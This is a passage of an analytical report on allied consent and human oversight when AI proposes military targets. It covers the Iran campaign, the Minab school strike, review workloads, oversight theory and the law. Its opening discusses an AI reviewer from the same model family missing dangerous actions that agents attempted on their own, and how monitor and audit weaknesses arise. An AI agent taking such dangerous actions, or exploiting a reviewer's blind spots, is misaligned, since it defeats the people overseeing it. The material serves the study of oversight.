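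Anthropic's AI reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent it reviews. It missed a larger share of the dangerous actions that agents attempted themselves than of the commands that experimenters inserted. Shared blind spots could be one reason, but the agents' own actions could also have been harder to judge. Testing a reviewer from another company on those actions would help to separate the two explanations.

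Who controls the reviewer matters as much as which components it shares with the agent it reviews. A vendor that supplies the reviewer for its own timetable agent chooses the reviewer's instructions and can change them. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. In their mathematical model, a company's own audit team using a second agent and the provider's logs finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends heavily on their assumptions, including that 90% of the second agent's misses come from causes it shares with the first. Even so, it is a reason to spend any additional money on whichever of the three areas has the lowest grade.

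The city's cheapest improvement is probably to write the timetable rules itself before the vendor's agent starts work, then use its own reviewer to check the timetable against them.

### Borrowing expertise

When no test or critic is good enough, an overseer can bring in someone who knows as much as the operator. The usual weakness of this arrangement is who pays that expert. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that in most audits of algorithms by outside firms, the audited company pays. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their best grade for control to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and who can enforce a right of access.

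Access is difficult even when both sides are willing. Bengio and colleagues list secure access for independent evaluators among their research priorities, because a developer won't hand over a valuable model to anyone who might leak it. An evaluator whom both governments trust could listen to the ally's secret recording and tell the red card holder only whether it supports the claim about rockets, without revealing whose phone the ally can tap. The evaluator would have to be someone the ally clears but does not control, and such people may be hard to find.

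Small states could also share experts. Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. A country would need 20 people to keep an image analyst, a linguist, a weapons engineer and an intelligence officer always available. Five countries could staff that team by contributing four people each. Before the Hawija strike, a shared team might have noticed that people lived in the industrial zone.

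The countries would then depend on the same team, so one mistaken analyst could mislead five governments. The ally would also have to clear every member, and might refuse to share with all five countries a file it would have shared with one. Facts are easier to pool than decisions because allies read the law of war differently and answer to different parliaments. Each country would still need its own lawyer and its own right to refuse.

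## What changes for allied consent when AI selects targets or acts on its own?

The hypothetical officer receives twelve proposals an hour, but a campaign planned with AI can produce far more. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This shows the pace an approving ally might face but not how the ally would cope, because the campaign was not run by a coalition like the one that bombed Hawija.

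### What is known about AI in the Iran war

The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images and other intelligence and presents possible targets to planners. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, claimed in a sworn court statement that Maven had helped American forces hit 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*).

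Stanley credited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, but did not explain how operators used it. According to Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the government filed his statement to get a lawsuit dismissed. The lawsuit threatened a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so Stanley had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

Press reports identify a different model, Anthropic's Claude. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed people familiar with the program. They said that Maven, running Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump had barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology and given them six months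 to remove it.

Both accounts may be true, since Maven could have run more than one model. An ally that had to approve a strike in those weeks might not have known which model had proposed it.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours | The Pentagon's AI chief, under oath | On the record, without details of how |
| Claude, inside Maven, proposed and ranked targets | Unnamed people, in the Washington Post | Reported, not confirmed |
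| People made the final decision on each target | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command | On the record, with no independent check |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven before the Minab strike | Unnamed officials, in Bloomberg | Reported; the investigation is unpublished |
| An AI system chose the school in Minab | No official | Not established |

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, and other counts differ slightly. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg.

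The site was once part of a military compound, and the database planners used still listed it as one. By 2017, satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database.

Planners also had little time. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. After staff cuts, nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

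This is evidence that people relied on the software for a check it did not make, but it is not evidence that the software selected the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack it. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

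IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a later test in which Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave several models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. The test shows that a current model can make this mistake even with recent pictures, but not that the military used any of the tested models for the strike.

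An ally with full access to the target file would have found a consistent description of a military site. The ally would have needed to ask when someone had last looked at the building and what other American agencies had recorded about it. A recent commercial satellite image, which needs no security clearance, might have been more useful than the whole file.

### More proposals than reviewers can check

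Suppose the officer's government gives her four reviewers who each work 480 minutes a day, or 1,920 minutes in total. Two of them must review each target for 40 minutes each, so a target takes 80 minutes of work. The team can therefore review 24 targets a day.

At twelve proposals an hour, the ally sends 240 in twenty hours. If the team divides its time equally, each of a target's two reviewers has four minutes to review it.

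| Proposals a day | Time from each reviewer per target | Reviewers needed to keep the full 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40 minutes | 4 |
| 240 | 4 minutes | 40 |
| 430 (average of the first month in Iran) | about 2 minutes 14 seconds | 72 |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 58 seconds | 167 |

In four minutes, a reviewer can read a summary, confirm that the building is not on the no-strike list and look at one picture. She can't trace a report to its source or work out who uses the building on weekdays. At that pace, she would handle 120 proposals a day and finish her fiftieth after a little over three hours. By that point in a session, Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands.

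An article in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure applies only if one person decides on every strike in turn. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than fourteen minutes for each strike, and planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand. The calculation is a fair warning about relying on a single approving officer, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target in Iran.

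The team could instead review 24 proposals properly and treat the other 216 as a group. If it picks the 24 at random and 12 of the 240 are mistaken, it has about a 73% chance of finding at least one mistake. Finding one might be enough to make the officer suspend approvals, but on average the team would find only 1.2 of the 12. If it reviews the proposals that look most dangerous, it relies on the ally's estimates of civilian harm, and the estimate for Hawija was zero.

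A small country can also limit how much it contributes. If it supplied aircraft for only 24 of every 1,000 strikes, its four reviewers could check each of those strikes in full, even on a day like the first in Iran. This would make it less useful to its ally, particularly against targets that appear suddenly, but it would know before joining how much it could check.

### Reasons that nobody can inspect

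After a bad strike, investigators can ask the analysts what they saw and what they assumed. War on the Rocks cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed both. If nobody can trace how a model reached its recommendation, investigators may not be able to reconstruct what the recommendation was based on, and an ally won't be able to do so before the strike either.

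The officer doesn't always need the model's reasoning. If the ally shows her a dated picture of rockets going into a building, it matters little whether a person or a program found the picture. Her decision is harder when the recommendation rests on thousands of phone signals and vehicle movements, because no single item shows that the building is a target. She must then rely again on the ally's record of similar recommendations.

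The officer also can't see what the software left out. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap", in which the system determines which options a commander sees. She could refuse a 14:20 strike without learning that the software had also evaluated one at night.

### Whose standard applies

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a scene much like the officer's. An Australian commander receives a target from a partner's AI system, which gives it a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty of them. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" and has no written procedure for finding out.

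The allies' official wordings are similar enough to hide differences in what they require in practice. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", but Australia was not among them. According to The Cove's article, the three allied wordings rest on the same law of war but imply different training, procedures and records.

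Australia had not chosen a standard in its published doctrine. In practice, according to the article, its commanders follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. For example, the software's designers must decide how likely it must be that a building is military before the software recommends a strike. If the ally accepts a lower likelihood than Australia would, an Australian commander who approves a recommendation without checking it applies the ally's standard.

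The Cove's article offers draft procedures that a unit could adopt without waiting for new doctrine. One requires a second person's approval for any recommendation from a partner. Another gives the legal officer five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence the country holds "independent of the AI". That is the right question, but an officer without such evidence would have to answer no almost every time. The list would also work better for planned strikes than for the thirty-second decision that inspired it, which would leave six seconds per question.

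### Machines that another navy can steer

A red card works because the officer's own pilots obey her. It works less well if an ally can operate her country's equipment directly.

AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, is moving towards this. In February 2026, more than 200 of its personnel tested about thirty autonomous systems on Australia's east coast, according to Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), an opinion article. The tests included a live strike by a one-way attack munition, a weapon that destroys itself when it hits. Earlier exercises in the series had shown that the three navies could control one another's autonomous equipment.

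Suppose a British operator controls an Australian drone boat. If Australia objects to a mission, it can no longer just tell its own crew to stay in port. It has to learn about the mission in time to take back control. Australia could avoid this problem by letting the British steer the boat but requiring an Australian code before it can fire, much as the Thor missile needed keys from both the American and British governments. But jamming could then block the code when the boat needed to fire in self-defense.

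The larger ally can also be the one without a say. Global Security Review warns that if an ally's autonomous system opens fire in a place the United States has promised to defend, Washington could have to deal with an escalation it never approved. In that case, the ally would be the operator and the United States the overseer.

### Agents in an ally's networks

National standards differ for software too. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two states use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware picks its own targets and disables military systems, but the effects spread to civilian systems. One state considers the operation an "attack" under the law of war, so it must verify targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians. The other considers it an ordinary military operation and does not think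 those rules apply.

If the first state has to approve the second state's plan, it can't assume anyone has done the checks its own law requires. It would have to ask for them or do them itself. The malware may also choose targets that neither state knew about when the first gave consent.

The same difference could arise when an ally sends a defensive team to look for intruders in the officer's own country. Suppose the team brings an AI agent and the government gives it access to three networks. The agent finds that an intruder has moved from one of them into a hospital's network, and proposes to follow the intruder and delete its code. The team may consider this routine, but deleting the wrong file could stop the hospital's equipment.

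AI in cyberspace can act across jurisdictions and layers of a network faster than people can follow, according to the Lieber Institute's article. The host should therefore build its limits into the accounts it gives the agent instead of relying on staff to watch it. The accounts could open only the three networks, allow the agent to read but not delete, and expire after a week. The intruder might escape while the host considers a wider search, so the host could let the agent disconnect an infected computer without asking if the hospital doesn't depend on that computer. Staff can reconnect it later.

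### A prediction from 2020

Lin-Greenberg foresaw many of these problems in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that AI would strain alliance decisions by leaving allies less time to deliberate, giving them opaque advice that they would trust to different degrees, and helping enemies spread distrust among them with fake recordings and other disinformation.

The Iran campaign supports his point about time, except that he expected fast enemies and fleeting targets to set the pace. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for checking targets. The attacking government chose that pace, which AI made possible. Allies who can't keep up could therefore ask it to slow down, which would be pointless if the enemy were setting the pace.

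Lin-Greenberg expected commanders to hesitate to trust systems they could not understand. In a 2018 survey he cites, 13% of people in Japan trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. At Minab, staff reportedly made the opposite mistake by trusting Maven to catch errors it was not checking for. Both problems could occur in the same coalition if the country that runs the tool relies on it too much while a partner that has never used it distrusts every recommendation. Neither reaction would help the partner tell good recommendations from bad.

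He also warned that technology companies might refuse military work, as Google had when its employees protested against an earlier stage of Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon ended its partnership with Anthropic, which, according to Gungor, had refused to let Claude be used for fully automated strikes or domestic mass surveillance. Such a dispute can lead the operator to replace a model its allies know, and the allies then have to build up a track record with the new one.

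The Iran campaign does not test the prediction about disinformation, because it didn't depend on many governments agreeing.

Lin-Greenberg suggested that allies could combine intelligence through secure multiparty computation, which lets a program work on data from several parties without revealing any party's data to the others. This could produce better targets, and it might persuade a cautious ally to contribute. But nobody could show the approving officer the inputs behind the result.

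### Advance consent

He also proposed that allies give more consent in advance, as NATO has done before. In the 1970s, analysts cut their estimate of how long the Soviet Union and its allies needed to prepare an invasion from 30 days to 14, which left NATO four days to deliberate instead of a week. NATO responded by giving its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures. It later considered letting commanders shoot down incoming ballistic missiles without asking, because ministers could not meet while a missile was in flight.

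Advance consent is well suited to a missile in flight and poorly suited to a building that may store rockets. The missile is easy to recognise, and waiting would nearly always be worse. The building can look like any other and will usually still be there the next day.

The officer's country could consent narrowly, for example by letting the ally use its aircraft only against vehicles that are firing rockets, outside cities, no more than ten times a day, for one week. A vehicle that is firing is hard to mistake for something else, and the country can check the location and number of strikes itself. The cap and the end date limit the damage if the consent was a mistake.

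Narrow consent frees little time, however. If it covered half of the 240 daily proposals, the reviewers would have eight minutes for each of the others instead of four. To get back to 40 minutes each, it would have to cover 216. A government that wanted proper reviews might therefore keep widening the class until it included buildings in towns.

The most serious objection is that advance consent makes the government decide when it knows less. When it signs, it doesn't know which vehicle the ally will find, on which street, or who will be standing beside it. In Mosul and Minab, the error was about whether the building still matched its classification on file, so a government that had agreed in advance to strikes on military compounds would not have noticed the school.

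How much the officer loses through advance consent depends on what she would have learned at the gate. With four minutes and a two-line summary, she might have learned almost nothing. She would then be approving or refusing a whole class anyway, and her government could make that choice more carefully with a month to decide. With forty minutes and a recent picture, she might have seen the playground.

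Conditions on consent can make up for some of what the approving officer doesn't know. For example, the consent could require a picture less than a day old and lapse if the ally changes the model. But the ally's staff or software would decide whether each strike met the conditions, so the officer would need to check a sample of the pictures afterwards.

Political circumstances are harder to write into a condition. In British targeting, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser on whether it should. Its example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is secretly discussing a ceasefire. A list of approved targets written a month earlier would not mention those talks. The government therefore must be able to suspend its consent at once without giving a reason, because the reason may be secret.

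### Published rules and a common way to stop

Global Security Review proposes that allies publish "national authority profiles" that set out when a country's machines may open fire, what triggers a request for human approval, and how to cancel a pending action. A coalition commander could then avoid giving a machine a task its owner doesn't allow, and the officer would learn before joining whether the ally's machines require human approval at all.

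The article also contains the best argument against publishing the profiles, which is that an enemy could study the differences between allies and provoke the one whose machines are least likely to respond. Sharing the profiles only among allies would reduce that risk, though the enemy could still learn some of the rules by testing how the machines react. The officer would also have to trust that the software follows the published rule. Two countries could both require a person to review "doubtful" targets but set the threshold for doubt at very different levels.

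The article also proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country it belongs to. If every ally could use it, each would have a veto over the others' machines, which is much more than the red card gives them. Larger allies would probably accept it only if each country kept the right to restart its own machines, or if the procedure applied only in emergencies.

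An enemy who stole a shared stop signal could also halt the whole coalition. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a halted air defence lets missiles through. And the signal may not arrive when it is most needed. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. Such a drone could carry a timer that makes it return if it loses contact, but it would then turn back from the jammed area it was sent into.

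### Safeguards from nuclear command

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a related danger. Soldiers normally obey orders, but they can question or delay them, and refuse those that are clearly unlawful. As machines replace soldiers, fewer people control more of the force, and a hacker, a coup plotter or a faulty system at the top could misdirect much of it. Nuclear states have long had to control overwhelming force through a few people, and Torges groups their safeguards into three types. The paper covers a country's own forces, but an ally could adapt each type of safeguard to the systems it lends to a coalition.

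| Safeguard | How it works | How a lending country could use it | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force obeys only orders that cryptographic checks show to be genuine | Require its own code before a weapon fires | A genuine order can name the wrong building |
| Containment | No single post can reach the whole force, and its parts don't share one weakness | Cap how many of its systems a partner controls at once | The partner can't combine forces as quickly |
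| Soundness of command | Several parties must agree to commit the force, or those lower down may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Hold a second key for each new type of target | The commander has to accept a limit on his own power |

Allied consent is a check on whether orders are sound. Torges points out that commanders often resist such checks because they restrict commanders' control, which the other two safeguards protect. A country that lends equipment has some leverage because it can require a second key as a condition of the loan, but this works only if the operator can't easily do without the equipment.

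Requiring a second key for every strike would also recreate the reviewers' workload. The Iran campaign averaged more than 400 strikes a day, while nuclear launch orders are extremely rare. The second key therefore makes more sense for a few large decisions, such as extending strikes from airfields to power stations.

Designers could automate the lower-level refusals that Torges describes by building machines that reject clearly unlawful orders. But a machine that checked the Minab target against its database would have found it listed as a military compound and accepted the order.

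### The case for fewer human checks

In June 2026, Semafor cited a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

The strongest reason for dropping some checks is that they may achieve little. If a reviewer with four minutes rarely notices a mistake, her approval delays the strike, adds little protection, and may make the planners less careful. Software can compare every target with the latest picture without fatigue. After Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for signs that a target should be disqualified. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found anomalies.

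A War on the Rocks article accepts that militaries can't keep their present reviews and also use AI at full speed, and it proposes using AI to improve the reviews. One model would propose targets, and a second would challenge each proposal on legal, ethical and strategic grounds and flag anything that might offend coalition partners. Allied governments would agree now on which judgements to leave to people. The second model would help the officer only if it had access to the ally's evidence.

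Opponents reply that nobody has shown that AI makes strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation into early American uses of military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after its introduction, although other changes in the campaign could have contributed. Responding to the Vals test, Anthropic said today's leading models "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

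Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. By his standard, it is a serious problem that the Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab. An ally that can't see the results of earlier strikes has little basis for agreeing to fewer checks on the next ones.

Speed also matters less in some campaigns than in others. A human check may make it impossible to stop incoming missiles, or for a drone that has lost contact to act. A strike on a building can usually wait an hour, unless the attacker wants surprise. O'Connor relays reports that by July, Admiral Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, while the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes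 with victory.

If Britain did change its rule, its partners would have to reconsider consent they had already given. A country that lends Britain an air base may have agreed on the understanding that a person would choose each target. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans, and he suggests that Germany or South Korea might refuse to allow such weapons on its territory. An ally that wants to keep the option of refusing could make human target selection a condition of its basing agreement, so that a change in the partner's rules would end its permission.

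## When does human approval count as meaningful oversight?

A country that lends its bases on condition that people choose the targets also has to define what counts as choosing. A planner who approves 240 proposals in twenty hours has formally chosen each one. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have tried to work out what else is needed for approval to count as meaningful oversight.

### Four conditions

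Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view, a person can do that reliably only if she has causal power (some action of hers would avert the harm), epistemic access (she knows about the danger and the remedy), self-control (she is able to act on her decision) and fitting intentions (she wants to avert the harm).

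An overseer has causal power if she can make a difference to the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button gives her no such power, and neither does a procedure in which staff routinely ignore her objections. She still has causal power if she has a real option that she would dislike using, so an officer whose refusal would annoy an ally has the power to refuse.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough for the task, not that she knows everything. This can include knowledge of a place and its customs, such as the fact that people lived in Hawija's industrial zone. Self-control means that she can choose any of the available actions and follow through. She may lack it if she is exhausted, or if the job is so dull that she can't keep her mind from wandering. Fitting intentions mean that she tries to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer without them,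 a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what the system does. Sterz and colleagues leave open how to set that level.

Their definition of moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By this account, an overseer who couldn't have known that a proposal was harmful isn't morally responsible for approving it. She may still be responsible for an earlier choice, such as agreeing to sign proposals she had no means of judging.

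### Which conditions the officer meets

The table applies the conditions to the officer who receives twelve proposals an hour.

| Condition | The officer's position | What her government could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can always keep her own aircraft out, but the ally can often send others | Forces or tools that the ally can't replace, or a second key |
| Epistemic access | She knows her country's law, politics and aircraft, but not what is in the building | Analysts, recent pictures, records of how earlier strikes turned out |
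| Self-control | She can concentrate at first, and probably less well after four hours | Shorter shifts and a cap on proposals |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to spare civilians, and she also wants to keep the ally's goodwill | A career that doesn't depend on the ally's opinion of her |

Whether the overseer has enough causal power depends on which risk her approval is meant to reduce, since her veto protects her own country better than it protects the people in the building. She most clearly fails the condition of epistemic access.

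Her intentions are harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must check hiring software for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the software is unfair, because the remedy may be to invite people who look weaker on paper. The officer has a similar conflict if her government also expects her to keep relations with the ally smooth. If she must explain each refusal in writing but can approve with one click, she may also approve a doubtful proposal because she has no good explanation ready. Requiring a one-line reason for either answer would remove that pressure.

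*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the conditions into five questions that an organisation can ask about a particular overseer. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Three of the questions cover the condition of knowledge: whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether she can notice it, and whether she can interpret it. The other two are whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists.

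Distinguishing the ways an overseer can lack knowledge helps in choosing a remedy. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on their screens, so they failed either to notice it or to understand it. Training or a clearer display might help people like them, but neither would help the officer, who never receives the information.

### Can an institution supply what the individual lacks?

Several people can share oversight. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers. In a hospital where software reads head scans, the real-time layer involves a radiologist correcting a wrong report about one patient. The systemic layer involves looking for patterns across many cases, such as a rise in missed bleeds, and changing the software or how staff use it. The compliance layer involves checking that the hospital follows regulations and contracts.

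The officer works in the real-time layer, and a small country may have nobody in the others. Analysts at home could study a month of strikes and tell her which kinds of proposal turned out badly. An official could check whether the ally was delivering the pictures and casualty reports it had promised, and suspend consent if it wasn't. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which leaves more to the slower layers and to limits that people set before the system starts. But the slower layers can prevent only later harm, so they can't protect the people in the building today.

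An institution can also meet every condition for effective oversight without any one person in it meeting them all. Suppose an analyst in the capital knows that the building is a bakery, and an officer at headquarters has the right to refuse the strike. Neither is an effective overseer alone, and the strike goes ahead unless the analyst's knowledge reaches the officer in time. The two would probably be effective together if they had a direct line and the officer had to wait for the analyst's answer. Sterz and colleagues define the conditions for individuals, although they say that their definition of responsibility could extend to groups.

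Adding people can also weaken responsibility. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and found that two people held the role of overseer and that each might leave the work to the other. They recommended clearer roles.

Of these conditions, an institution has the least direct influence over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that varied, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but says designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. Expertise can also fade. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the skills they need to oversee it, and cite research on doctors who perform colonoscopies. If the officer's image analysts let software find the rockets every day, they may become worse at noticing its mistakes, so they would need regular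 practice without it.

### Meaningful human control

UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began in 2014. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) recounts that the talks have often centred on "meaningful human control", and asks whether control is meaningful when an operator approves a targeting decision by a neural network whose reasoning she can't grasp.

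In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" by two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system, including the people in it, should respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second is that an outcome should be traceable to at least one person involved in design or operation who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

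Neither part requires a person to approve each action. Suppose a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles but holds its fire when an object behaves like an airliner. If the captain who switched it on understood its limits, the gun could be under meaningful human control without anyone approving its shots.

The officer's approval might fail both conditions. If the ally's software would propose the same strike whether the building held rockets or flour, and she would approve it either way, the decision doesn't depend on the fact that matters most. Tracing fails if the contractor understands the software but doesn't know about the strike, the commander ordered the strike but can't interpret the score, and the officer who signed understands neither the software nor the strike. Her signature shows who approved the strike, but it doesn't satisfy tracing, because she didn't understand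 the system.

The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. A system that applies the ally's limit on civilian deaths is under the ally's control, but it may ignore a stricter limit set by the officer's parliament. Her country can influence the outcome through her refusals, or by having its limits entered in the software before planning starts. The second way doesn't depend on her noticing anything at 14:15.

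Tracking is hard to establish from ordinary records because it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. An overseer could test it by changing one fact in a practice file, such as replacing rockets with flour, and checking whether the proposal or the approval changes.

### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as education and the courts. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,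 authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover causal power and knowledge fairly well but barely address intentions, although the Act's fines give companies a reason to take oversight seriously. Article 14 also does not require the overseer to understand the system's input, such as a phone recording or an old photograph, which the officer would need to do. The list describes what the overseer must be able to do, so an organisation could satisfy much of it with an overseer who never overrides anything.

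One paragraph comes closer to an approval gate. It requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features before anyone acts on the match. It allows exceptions, for instance in policing and border control.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A programmer's coding agent will often fall outside Article 14, so its approval gate is the developer's choice. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight rules a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

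The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't help the red card holder. A housing agency that bought similar software to rank applicants for benefits could have duties to the person who approves its decisions that an air force doesn't have to the red card holder.

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, and Military Times was still citing the 2023 version in September 2026. The directive covers fully and partly autonomous weapons, and under it the people in charge of such a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that allies interpret differently. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Because it governs weapons, software that only recommends target buildings to a planner falls largely outside it, even if the planner accepts every recommendation.

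### The duty to verify, and who answers for a strike

The law of war applies whatever software a force uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but many lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law that binds every state.

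An officer who commits her country's aircraft arguably decides on an attack. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, and in four minutes she can check very little. But the strike could often wait, and her government decided how many reviewers to send. If feasibility includes those choices, approving strikes at that pace could breach the duty even though she did all she could in each four minutes. If it covers only the moment of decision, a state could lower its own legal standard by assigning too few reviewers. The treaty's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

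The officer's ignorance doesn't relieve her country of responsibility for its own forces. Goddard explains that when two states carry out a strike together, each is responsible under its own obligations, so the strike can be lawful for one and unlawful for the other. A state is responsible for its forces even when they follow a foreign commander's orders that contradict its own instructions.

Courts may also count control that a country could have used but didn't. Goddard discusses a 2013 judgment in which the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the state responsible for how Dutch peacekeepers evicted people from their compound at Srebrenica. One reason was that the Dutch government could have prevented the evictions if it had known about them in time. On that reasoning, a country that can always refuse a proposal remains in control, even if its officer can't tell a good proposal from a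 bad one. Goddard notes that this view of control is remarkably broad and comes from the courts of one country.

The incentives change if a country only helps another, for example by lending an air base. It is then responsible only if it knew the circumstances of the unlawful act, and the act must be unlawful for both states. As Goddard points out, a country that chooses not to ask what the aircraft are doing arguably bears no responsibility. A government that lends a base may therefore have a legal reason to keep its approver uninformed, whereas a government using its own aircraft has good reason to inform its officer, because ignorance does not remove its responsibility.

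### Where the UN talks stand

States have not yet agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block new rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), around 100 countries at the convention's review conference in Geneva wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

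The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Over the next two years, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to limit the rest.

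Even a strong treaty might not address the officer's problem. Supporters mainly want to restrict weapons that select and attack targets with limited or no human intervention, but a person approves every strike on her screen. Negotiators would have to decide whether that approval must meet any standard or whether a person's presence is enough.

### Does a named decision preserve accountability?

People who favour having a named person make the decision argue that a court or parliament can question a person, who can explain herself and face punishment, and that knowing this may make her more careful. They also argue that people can notice things a system would miss. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the US Congress, opened a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026 with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Iraq in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine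 gun from a car to celebrate their brother's wedding. Ellison saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold their fire.

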